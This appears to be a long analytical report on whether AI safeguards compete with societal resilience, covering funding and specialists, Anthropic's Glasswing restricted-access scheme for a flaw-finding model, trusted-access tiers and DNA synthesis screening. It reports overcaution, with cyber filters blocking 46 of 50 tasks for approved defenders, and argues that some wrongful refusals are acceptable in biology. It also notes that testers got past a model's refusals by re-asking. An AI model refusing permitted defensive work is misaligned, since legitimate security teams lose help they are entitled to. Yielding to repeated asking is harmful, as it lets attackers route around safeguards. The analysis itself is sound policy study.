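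AI companies are usually the main competitors for hiring computer scientists. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an institute staffed by former employees of OpenAI and Google. Most of them would probably have stayed in the AI industry if the institute hadn't hired them, so hiring them took little talent from hospitals or utilities.

Funders also compete for staff. Jacob Trefethen, who now works on the OpenAI Foundation's health grants, previously led science and health grantmaking at Coefficient Giving. Those grants totaled more than $500 million, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. For a funder whose growth depends on staff time, losing an experienced grantmaker could matter more than losing a donation.

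Pay is likely to give specialists a growing reason to choose AI safety over CISA. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries so that they can compete for top talent, while CISA plans to take $18 million out of its fund for extra cybersecurity pay and limit bonuses to a narrower range of jobs. But the US government also pushed many specialists out itself, and investment in safeguards did not cause those departures. In 2026, CISA planned to hire about 300 people to fill some of the gaps.

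Training can eventually ease the shortage. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a programme for new AI safety researchers that accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of the programme's alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. The low acceptance rate suggests that the field lacks training places and supervisors more than it lacks interested people. Hospitals gain little from this training in the short run, because AI alignment researchers aren't trained to restore patient records.

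### Spending on capabilities

Spending on AI safeguards and spending on societal resilience are both small compared with the cost of building AI. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a Fortune report from November 2026, puts Anthropic's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

The main resilience commitments total about $1.9 billion at face value. This is the sum of OpenAI's pledge, Britain's £295 million and the companies' £200 million in kind (both converted at an assumed $1.30 to the pound), Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants so far in 2026, and all of the OpenAI Foundation's first AI Resilience grants. Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety grants for 2026, the British institute's extra money and Nvidia's gift total about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's commitments alone are more than 400 times either total.

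The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Anthropic will pay its $895 billion over several years, and the smaller totals leave out developers' own safeguards as well as ordinary spending by hospitals, utilities and agencies such as CISA. But even spread over ten years, Anthropic's commitments would come to about $90 billion a year, over 40 times the resilience total. Safeguard spending equal to 1% of those commitments would be about $9 billion, more than twice the $1.9 billion and $1.4 billion totals combined.

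An AI developer's safeguards compete much more directly with its capabilities work than with any hospital's budget, because the two kinds of work use the same chips and many of the same engineers. Gan expresses the tradeoff in computing power as *i* + *x* + *s* = 1, where *i* is the share that serves customers, *x* the share for capability research and *s* the share for safety research.

In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. If a developer doubles its safety share from 5% to 10% by taking the difference from capability research, Gan's formulas imply that it builds up safety knowledge about 21% faster and reaches the end of that progression about 18 days later. The delay looks modest, but developers in a race may not want to accept it. Gan finds that in the main scenario, they race so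 fast chiefly because they are competing for commercial leadership.

In the model, the speed of development also matters more than the share of computing power devoted to safety. If every developer devoted 25% to safety but kept racing, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If they all followed a common limit on capability research instead, it would fall to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages.

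Developing AI capabilities can also compete with resilience for resources. A chip that runs a utility's security checks under OpenAI's programme cannot train a new model at the same time, so a developer short of computing power has a reason to offer less of this help. Governments face a similar choice. The US budget that would cut CISA also includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, although the White House would take that money from clean energy programmes, not cyber defence.

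On this evidence, safeguards compete most strongly with capabilities, for chips and engineers inside AI companies. Safeguards and resilience compete within foundations and some government budgets, more often for specialists than for money. An AI company's work on filters hardly competes with a hospital's work on securing its network.

Over a longer period, spending on capabilities may also help fund both safeguards and resilience. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If 5% of that went to AI safety and biosecurity, it would be $2 billion a year, well above what Coefficient Giving has committed to the two in any year so far. But Berger's projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. If investors lose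 confidence in AI, grants for safeguards and resilience could both shrink without either having displaced the other.

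## Restricted access: time gained for defenders and help withheld from them

AI companies can give defenders access to their models as well as money. When a company restricts a capable model, attackers have to wait for it, which gives defenders time to repair their systems. But many of the people who do the repairs can't use the model either, so the restriction can raise or lower resilience. The largest test so far is Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos model, which began in April 2026.

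### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and a scheme for sharing it. By Anthropic's account, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

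Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

After a flaw is found, someone has to reproduce it to confirm that it is real, then judge how serious it is. The software's maintainers then write and release a patch that removes the flaw, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Until an organisation does so, an attacker with an equally capable model can find the same flaw and use it against that organisation.

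Access widened in stages. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were to join in June, including some in power, water and health care. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public therefore waited about nine weeks for most of the new class's abilities, and its hacking abilities stayed restricted.

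In August, Anthropic gave more defenders access to the security abilities of a newer model, Mythos 5, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). It also created a fund of $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme for vetted users.

### What defenders found and fixed

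A progress report from May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

Later totals were much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, plus 5,500 that Anthropic found in open-source software by October. Across both groups, more than 33,000 flaws were rated high or critical. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

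Anthropic does not appear to have published how many of the 129,000 flaws its partners have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site about AI, points out that when companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch their own products, outsiders cannot count the repairs. Only the open-source work is open to inspection. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how far that work had got by 2 November:

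| Stage | Open-source findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an outside check. Only 1,862 reports had gone through the firms, so as many as 4,100 confirmed flaws may not yet have been reported.

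Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard counted 421 patches in early September, about 208 more than two months earlier. At that pace, clearing the other 4,458 reports would take more than three years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but the backlog was clearly growing faster than maintainers were fixing flaws.

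The main shortage was of people. By May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they lacked capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Anthropic's own reports can waste their time too. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed the other nine.

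Claude also tends to overrate the severity of findings. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, judges the project more harshly than the dashboard warrants. It counts only 217 repairs because it uses Anthropic's public list of individual findings rather than the dashboard's total. It also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time. Comparing them with similar flaws that other people found would help show which explanation is right.

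The effect of the restriction is also disputed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims. If Schneier is right, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with public models. Anthropic agrees that public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. The restriction may therefore have delayed skilled attacks more than it delayed the discovery of flaws.

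### How long the delay lasted

How long the restriction could help depended on how soon attackers could download a comparable model. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues put this lag at 3 to 12 months. The lag varies with the capability and seems to have been longer in the past. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months.

For hacking, the best figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks and also tested it in simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the tasks as the best closed models from February. On the simulated networks, it matched a model from November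 2025. Those networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

Open-weight models were also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, versus about $85 with the closed comparison models. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. An attacker with a small budget could therefore try many targets as soon as such a model became good enough.

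In July it still seemed that Mythos might keep its lead for some time. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%.

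Moonshot released its next model in October and the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks before release, so the model matched Anthropic's even though its ability had reportedly been reduced.

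Defenders chosen for Glasswing had about seven months from the start of the scheme until an open-weight model in the same class came out. Shortly before that release, thousands of reported open-source flaws still had no known patch. Partners may have fixed a much larger share of the flaws in their own products, since they control the code and employ the engineers.

The next period of restricted access begins before defenders have finished the work from the last one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. As new models find flaws that older ones missed, maintainers still working through the spring's reports will receive more.

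### From a patch to a protected hospital

Most hospitals, water utilities and small public agencies do not write the software they depend on. They benefit from Glasswing when a supplier fixes a flaw and they install the fix. Good public figures on how long this installation takes are hard to find, so nobody can say with confidence whether a delay of 4 to 7 months is long enough.

By convention, researchers who find a software flaw keep it secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably leaves out the slowest cases, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

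The time that restricted access gives a hospital to install a patch can depend on how long the flaw waits to be checked. Suppose attackers get a comparable model 150 days after defenders do. If the defenders find a flaw on the first day, check it within 30 days and write a patch in another 14, the hospital has 106 days to install it. If the flaw waits 120 days for someone to check it, the hospital has only 16.

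A hospital also receives more patches when its suppliers find more flaws. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The hospital's technicians must check that each patch does not break something else, such as the link between a scanner and the patient records. Without extra staff, they must either delay patches or test them less.

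Testing patches less has its own dangers. On 17 November 2026 a classified internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down. CBS News reported in *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and other sources attributed the outage to the patching of flaws in PHP, a common programming language. Toropin and Tucker (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* that the NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance".

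The disruption lasted into a second day, and the agency closed its headquarters campus to most employees on the first evening. According to a source in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), classified national security work continued. It was not known whether AI or a person had found the flaws, so the outage is weak evidence about the harm from AI-driven haste. It does show that a patch can disrupt even an organisation with expert staff and backup systems, and a small hospital has much less of both.

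Anthropic advises organisations to test and install patches faster. It also recommends safer default settings, a second login check and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. These measures do not depend on any single patch arriving in time, and they would have helped the Monterrey water utility. They also work against flaws that nobody has found yet, which makes them especially valuable to an organisation that is always behind on its patches.

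Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, call Glasswing "important but insufficient". They want experts with AI tools to test schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses for weaknesses, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. Both measures would uncover more weaknesses, but a hospital that already cannot keep up with its patches would need money and staff to fix them.

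### Why filters block defenders

In security work, as with phishing emails, attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same thing. To confirm that a flaw is real, a defender may need to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. An attacker needs the same program. As the Mexican campaign showed, a model cannot check from the conversation alone whether someone is a security tester.

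Even an accurate filter can block more defenders than attackers if most of the people asking are defenders. Suppose a model receives 9,900 requests for exploits from defenders and 100 from attackers. A filter that blocks 95% of attackers' requests and 5% of defenders' requests will block 95 from attackers and 495 from defenders. If the developer loosens the filter so that it blocks only 1% of defenders' requests, it will block 99 of them, but more attackers will probably get through.

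Anthropic acknowledges that making safeguards both strong and precise enough for cybersecurity is a major challenge. In an earlier version of its rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, it also acknowledges that many security professionals do legitimate work of a kind that its filters restrict.

The Hacker News reports the clearest published measurements, which come from Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for ordinary users, and blocked 46 for users Anthropic had approved for defensive work. They blocked none for users approved to carry out simulated attacks, for whom the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

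The 92% refusal rate applies to these tasks, not to everything approved defenders ask of Claude. The tasks probably resemble attacks, since the tier for simulated attacks allowed all of them and the defensive tier allowed few. Claude should refuse far fewer requests from security teams to review code or sort through alerts. But it might refuse to help a team check whether an intruder could get from its office network to its pumps, even though the team is testing its own systems.

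A better measurement would take a sample of real requests from verified defenders and record how many the model refused, how many it answered less well and how much time the defenders lost. Counting only refusals would miss the last two, because Fable 5 often passes a restricted request to another model, whose answer may be useful but worse.

Figures for biology are even harder to find. Someone developing a vaccine may need to ask how a virus infects cells or evades immunity, and someone planning an attack might ask the same. Letting a dangerous request through could lead to much more harm than most cyberattacks cause, so an AI developer has good reason to accept more wrongful refusals. But unless the rate of these refusals is measured, neither the developer nor the public can tell how much legitimate research the filters hold back.

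### Trusted access

Trusted access schemes give vetted defenders capabilities that a company withholds from the public. Vetting provides information that a filter lacks about who is asking and whether they have permission to test a system. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels of access. Everyone gets the standard safeguards, verified defenders get more precise ones, and a few users with stronger verification get a more permissive model for authorised attacks on test systems.

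Anthropic's scheme also has three tiers above ordinary access. Its rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and the last column gives the results of its 50-task test:

| Access | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reviewing code, patching known flaws | No application needed | None | 50 of 50 |
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days | 46 of 50 |
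| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer | 0 of 50 |
| Specialized | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations only | No target | Not reported |

Independent researchers, volunteer open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can get only the Defense tier. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without certain industry credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates and show evidence of recent work. High demand has slowed reviews. The US government helps review every application for the top tier, which may put off organisations in other countries.

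Some of the least protected organisations may be unable to qualify. Even the Defense tier requires an organisation to confirm that its staff use a second login check and that it replaces certain access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it must also use login checks that resist phishing. A small clinic without these measures would have to adopt them before it could use the model to improve its security.

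Such rules make sense because an attacker who took over the clinic's account would gain the same capabilities. Anthropic also says that most critical infrastructure operators need only the Defense tier. A clinic or utility that wants more can hire an approved testing firm. The firm needs separate permission to work for clients, which is supposed to take about a week, and the client must pay the firm. An organisation with little money may therefore have trusted access mainly in theory.

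The schemes also give AI companies a new kind of power. Axios argues that success in cybersecurity used to depend largely on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an AI company mistakenly cut access to a restricted model, a security firm that had built its service around that model could lose clients, and its clients could lose protection during an attack.

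Broader access would reduce this dependence, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Vetting that many would be harder. If one approved account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker or had been taken over with a stolen password, attackers would control 30 accounts in a scheme of 300,000. Anthropic keeps and monitors records of most approved users' activity partly to catch such cases, so under trusted access investigators do some of the work that filters would otherwise do.

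### Weighing delay against obstruction

Whether a restriction helps depends on how much a general release would speed up attacks and how much it would speed up repairs. Suppose that during a restriction, attackers exploit a share *a* of the unfixed flaws each month and defenders fix a share *m*. Once everyone has the model, these shares rise to *b* and *n*. If attackers will get the model eventually in any case, the restriction reduces the total number of attacks when

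*b* / *a* > *n* / *m*

For example, suppose there are 1,000 flaws. During the restriction, attackers exploit 0.2% of the unfixed ones each month and defenders fix 5%. After release, attackers exploit 1% and defenders fix 10%. Release makes attacks five times as frequent but repairs only twice as fast, so restriction results in fewer attacks. Immediate release leads to 100 attacks in total, a six-month restriction to 84, and a twelve-month restriction to 72.

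If release instead let defenders fix 30% of the flaws each month, making repairs six times as fast, immediate release would be slightly better, with 33 attacks compared with 35 under a six-month restriction. A longer restriction widens the difference but does not change which policy leads to fewer attacks. The model leaves out new flaws and assumes constant rates, so it is useful mainly for showing what to measure.

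Restricted access probably affects some kinds of defender differently from others. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already receive more reports of flaws than they can handle, and a better tool for finding flaws would add to them. Wider access would speed up their repairs very little unless the model also wrote reliable patches. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-generated patches can introduce new risks, so people still have to review them.

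Companies that fix their own code have more to gain from access. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool based on a public model, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers. A software company with good engineers but no place in Glasswing might therefore have fixed many more flaws with Mythos, and the restriction probably left its customers less protected.

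Hospitals and utilities are more like the volunteers, at least for patching. They mostly install other people's repairs, and a hacking model does not make it easier to restart their systems without disrupting services. Access could still help them look for intruders or find weak settings. But staff, money and suppliers that deliver safe patches probably matter more to them than access to the most capable model.

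On this evidence, the restriction on Mythos probably helped defenders more than it hindered them in its first months. Selected defenders found many flaws, the companies best placed to fix widely used software had early access, and wider access would not have sped up the slowest part of the work much. The case that the restriction helped is weaker for capable defenders whom Anthropic left out. It also weakened for everyone in November, because attackers could now download a comparable model, while approved defenders still had to follow Anthropic's rules to use its model.

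There is little sign so far that the restriction made defenders relax. Suppliers released more patches after it began, and more than 100 companies warned in an open letter in August that time to prepare for AI-driven attacks was running short. Maintainers who asked for fewer reports did so because they were overloaded. But Anthropic chose partners with a strong interest in security, and nobody has compared them with similar organisations that heard about the restriction but did not get the model.

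About 150 organisations were to join Glasswing in June, and others presumably wanted to join but could not. If both groups shared how quickly they fixed flaws before and after June, researchers could estimate how much access had helped by comparing them. The data would need to cover the time from discovering a flaw to installing the patch, because a patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it.

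The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights offers another test, because attackers and previously excluded defenders got the model in the same month. If excluded companies then began fixing flaws much faster, the restriction had been slowing their repairs. If attacks on unpatched flaws rose sharply while repairs stayed slow, the restriction had been protecting those companies. Insurers and national cybersecurity agencies already hold some of the records needed, but few of those records cover the smallest hospitals and utilities.

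## DNA synthesis screening as a test case

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is too recent to show how concern about AI affects a resilience measure over many years. DNA synthesis screening has a longer record. Makers of synthetic DNA began checking customers' orders in the early 2000s, so we can compare how fast screening advanced before and after people began to worry about AI models. If work on AI models displaces work on resilience, progress on screening should have slowed once governments and companies turned to testing models.

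### How screening works

Laboratories can order DNA by sending its sequence to a supplier. Suppliers that screen orders check who the customer is and compare the sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Vaccine researchers have legitimate uses for such sequences, so an expert reviews any match and may ask what the order is for. Under a protocol that five large suppliers announced in 2009, the expert accepts the order, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or rejects it (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). If doubts remain, US guidance advises the supplier to contact the FBI.

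Expert review is expensive, and because DNA keeps getting cheaper to make while the experts' time does not, screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster and cheaper check, in which software would compare orders with a preselected, continually updated list without human review. Critics said this would be less effective than the screening many firms already did, and the two companies dropped the proposal within months.

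Screening checks the order and the customer, so it works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. In 2006, without help from an AI model, a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London. Better safeguards on AI models would therefore justify only a small cut in screening. But screening does not cover every route to a biological weapon. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University has warned that people can also alter DNA without having it made from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news story in *Science*.

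The largest gap is suppliers that do not take part in screening. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, though some of the others may screen without saying so. Suppliers that do screen have often compiled their own screening lists, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that a customer could try several companies, hoping that one will not flag the order.

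If 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would get through 28% of the time. Perfect software would reduce this to 20%, but persuading every supplier to use the existing software would reduce it to 10%. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could always get an order through until every supplier screened. For this reason Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and want it to be hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

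### Voluntary checks before modern AI

Suppliers started screening orders although no law required it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American company Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try out software that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. Other suppliers followed, partly because they feared scandal and partly because they hoped to influence any future regulation.

In December 2006 a US government advisory board recommended common screening standards and said that federal funding should depend on buying from suppliers that met them. An interagency group preferred voluntary guidelines, which were easier to update and needed no new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) was the first draft of these guidelines. Its stated aim was to reduce the risk from "individuals with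 ill intent". The final version followed in 2010.

Federal policy changed little for most of the next decade. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research group, found that most suppliers complied voluntarily, and that federally funded researchers bought so much of the DNA that a rule covering their purchases would give suppliers a strong reason to comply. In 2018, scientists published a way to make horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The White House began reviewing the guidelines that year, but the review soon lapsed, and the government did not restart it until August 2020.

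The revised guidelines appeared in the Federal Register (2023) on 13 October 2023. They covered RNA as well as DNA, and shorter sequences than before. The stated reasons for the changes included advances in molecular biology and the spread of benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make DNA without ordering it from an outside supplier. The review had begun years before the release of the chatbots that were famous by October 2023.

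### The AI order and the framework

Seventeen days later President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It told the agencies that fund life sciences research to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that screened. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to test how well screening worked. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, remarks that readers might be surprised to find DNA synthesis in an order about AI. The same order also covered tests of AI models' dangerous capabilities and what developers had to report to the government.

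The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set out the terms of the funding requirement. It calls screening "an effective, targeted measure to mitigate the potential for misuse of AI-enabled biotechnologies". The advisory board's idea had made no progress in federal policy for almost 17 years until an order about AI instructed agencies to act on it. This is the best evidence that concern about AI advanced screening.

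However, the idea was already gaining support for other reasons. In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, California passed a law requiring its state university system to develop guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards. Members of Congress introduced two federal bills on gene synthesis in July 2023, three months before the AI order. Concern about AI may have influenced one of them, since a sponsor, Representative Anna Eshoo, had written to the White House about AI and biosecurity in October 2022.

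Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. The 18 include letters, bills and strategies as well as orders, so the count is a better measure of interest than of protection. Only four mention AI in their titles, although others, such as the 2024 framework, discuss it in the text. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the increase to causes including the Covid-19 pandemic, intelligence about foreign bioweapons programmes and support from the industry. AI probably sped up a change that these other causes had started.

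### A replacement 15 months late

Linking screening to AI policy exposed it to disputes about AI regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, before NIST or the Department of Homeland Security had produced the standards and tests it called for. The screening framework remained, but Mehta and Hopkins say that losing the order behind it put its standing in doubt. A separate law or an order on biology would have been less exposed.

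The framework's first stage was due on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed an order on the safety and security of biological research, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers with strong screening. The plan also called for testing leading AI models, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.

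The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) says the policy takes account of AI and biology coming together, but places its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

| Step | What it did | Main stated concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidelines | Asked suppliers to screen voluntarily | Buyers with bad intentions |
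| October 2023 guidelines | Extended voluntary screening to more products and machines | New synthesis technology |
| October 2023 AI order | Told agencies to make screening a condition of funding | Misuse of AI in biology |
| 2024 framework | Set the terms of that condition | Misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology |
| May 2025 order | Demanded a replacement framework | Safety of biological research |
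| July 2025 AI Action Plan | Called for a rule for federally funded institutions | Misuse of AI in biology |
| November 2026 policy | Set up approved suppliers and independent checks | Safety of biological research, with AI as a factor |

AI was a reason for four of the seven steps, but Epstein and colleagues, Mehta and Hopkins, and the Congressional Research Service do not attribute any step to the result of a particular test of an AI model. Officials seem to have acted on a general expectation that AI would make biological attacks easier. Model evaluations may have contributed to that expectation, but there is no record of a government tightening screening in response to a laboratory or institute finding a dangerous ability.

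### The law in December 2026

The November policy will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy any synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA or benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the conditions. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, using a system that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

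Most of this is not yet in effect. On 30 November the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still advised research organisations to prepare before the purchasing deadlines, and the policy does not take full effect until October 2027. The 2024 framework would have lowered the screening threshold to 50 nucleotides in October 2026, so the new policy delays that step by about a year. However, under the new policy the government will verify screening systems and test suppliers, whereas the framework relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances.

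The policy does not cover private buyers, and no federal law requires suppliers to screen their orders. Other laws restrict some dangerous sequences, and a supplier can be liable for providing them to someone without authorisation. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom 王 quotes, hopes that suppliers will screen everyone once they have to screen federally funded customers. But NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

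Two bills in Congress would close this gap. The Senate version, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would make screening mandatory for every supplier selling to American customers and test compliance with audits and simulated attacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Both bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

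Britain published voluntary screening guidelines in October 2024. Mehta and Hopkins, writing two years later, find that the guidelines lack an enforcement mechanism like the American funding rule. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

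These differences don't match how much work each government does on AI models. Britain has one of the best-known institutes for testing models but only voluntary screening. The strictest European proposal is part of a biotechnology law, and New Zealand's stalled plan for compulsory screening is part of a gene technology bill. Concern about AI can help get screening onto a government's agenda, but ordinary biotechnology policy can also put it there.

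### A weakness that AI researchers found

AI can also make screening less effective. Software that looks for known dangerous sequences may miss a new one that does a similar job. A team led by Microsoft researchers found that the screening software suppliers used could not reliably recognise harmful proteins that AI design tools had altered (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2025).

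The team worked with suppliers and makers of screening software on a fix before publishing the results. The updated software was much better at detecting the altered proteins most likely to still work, but it still missed some. The tests took place entirely on computers, so they did not establish how many of the altered proteins would have been dangerous. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it is useful.

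In this case, AI researchers clearly improved a resilience measure. They knew what the design tools could do, looked for consequences outside the model, and took the problem to the people who could fix it. But the improvement came from risk assessment, not from refusals or filters. The design tools were openly available, so controls on a company's chatbot would have done little about the weakness.

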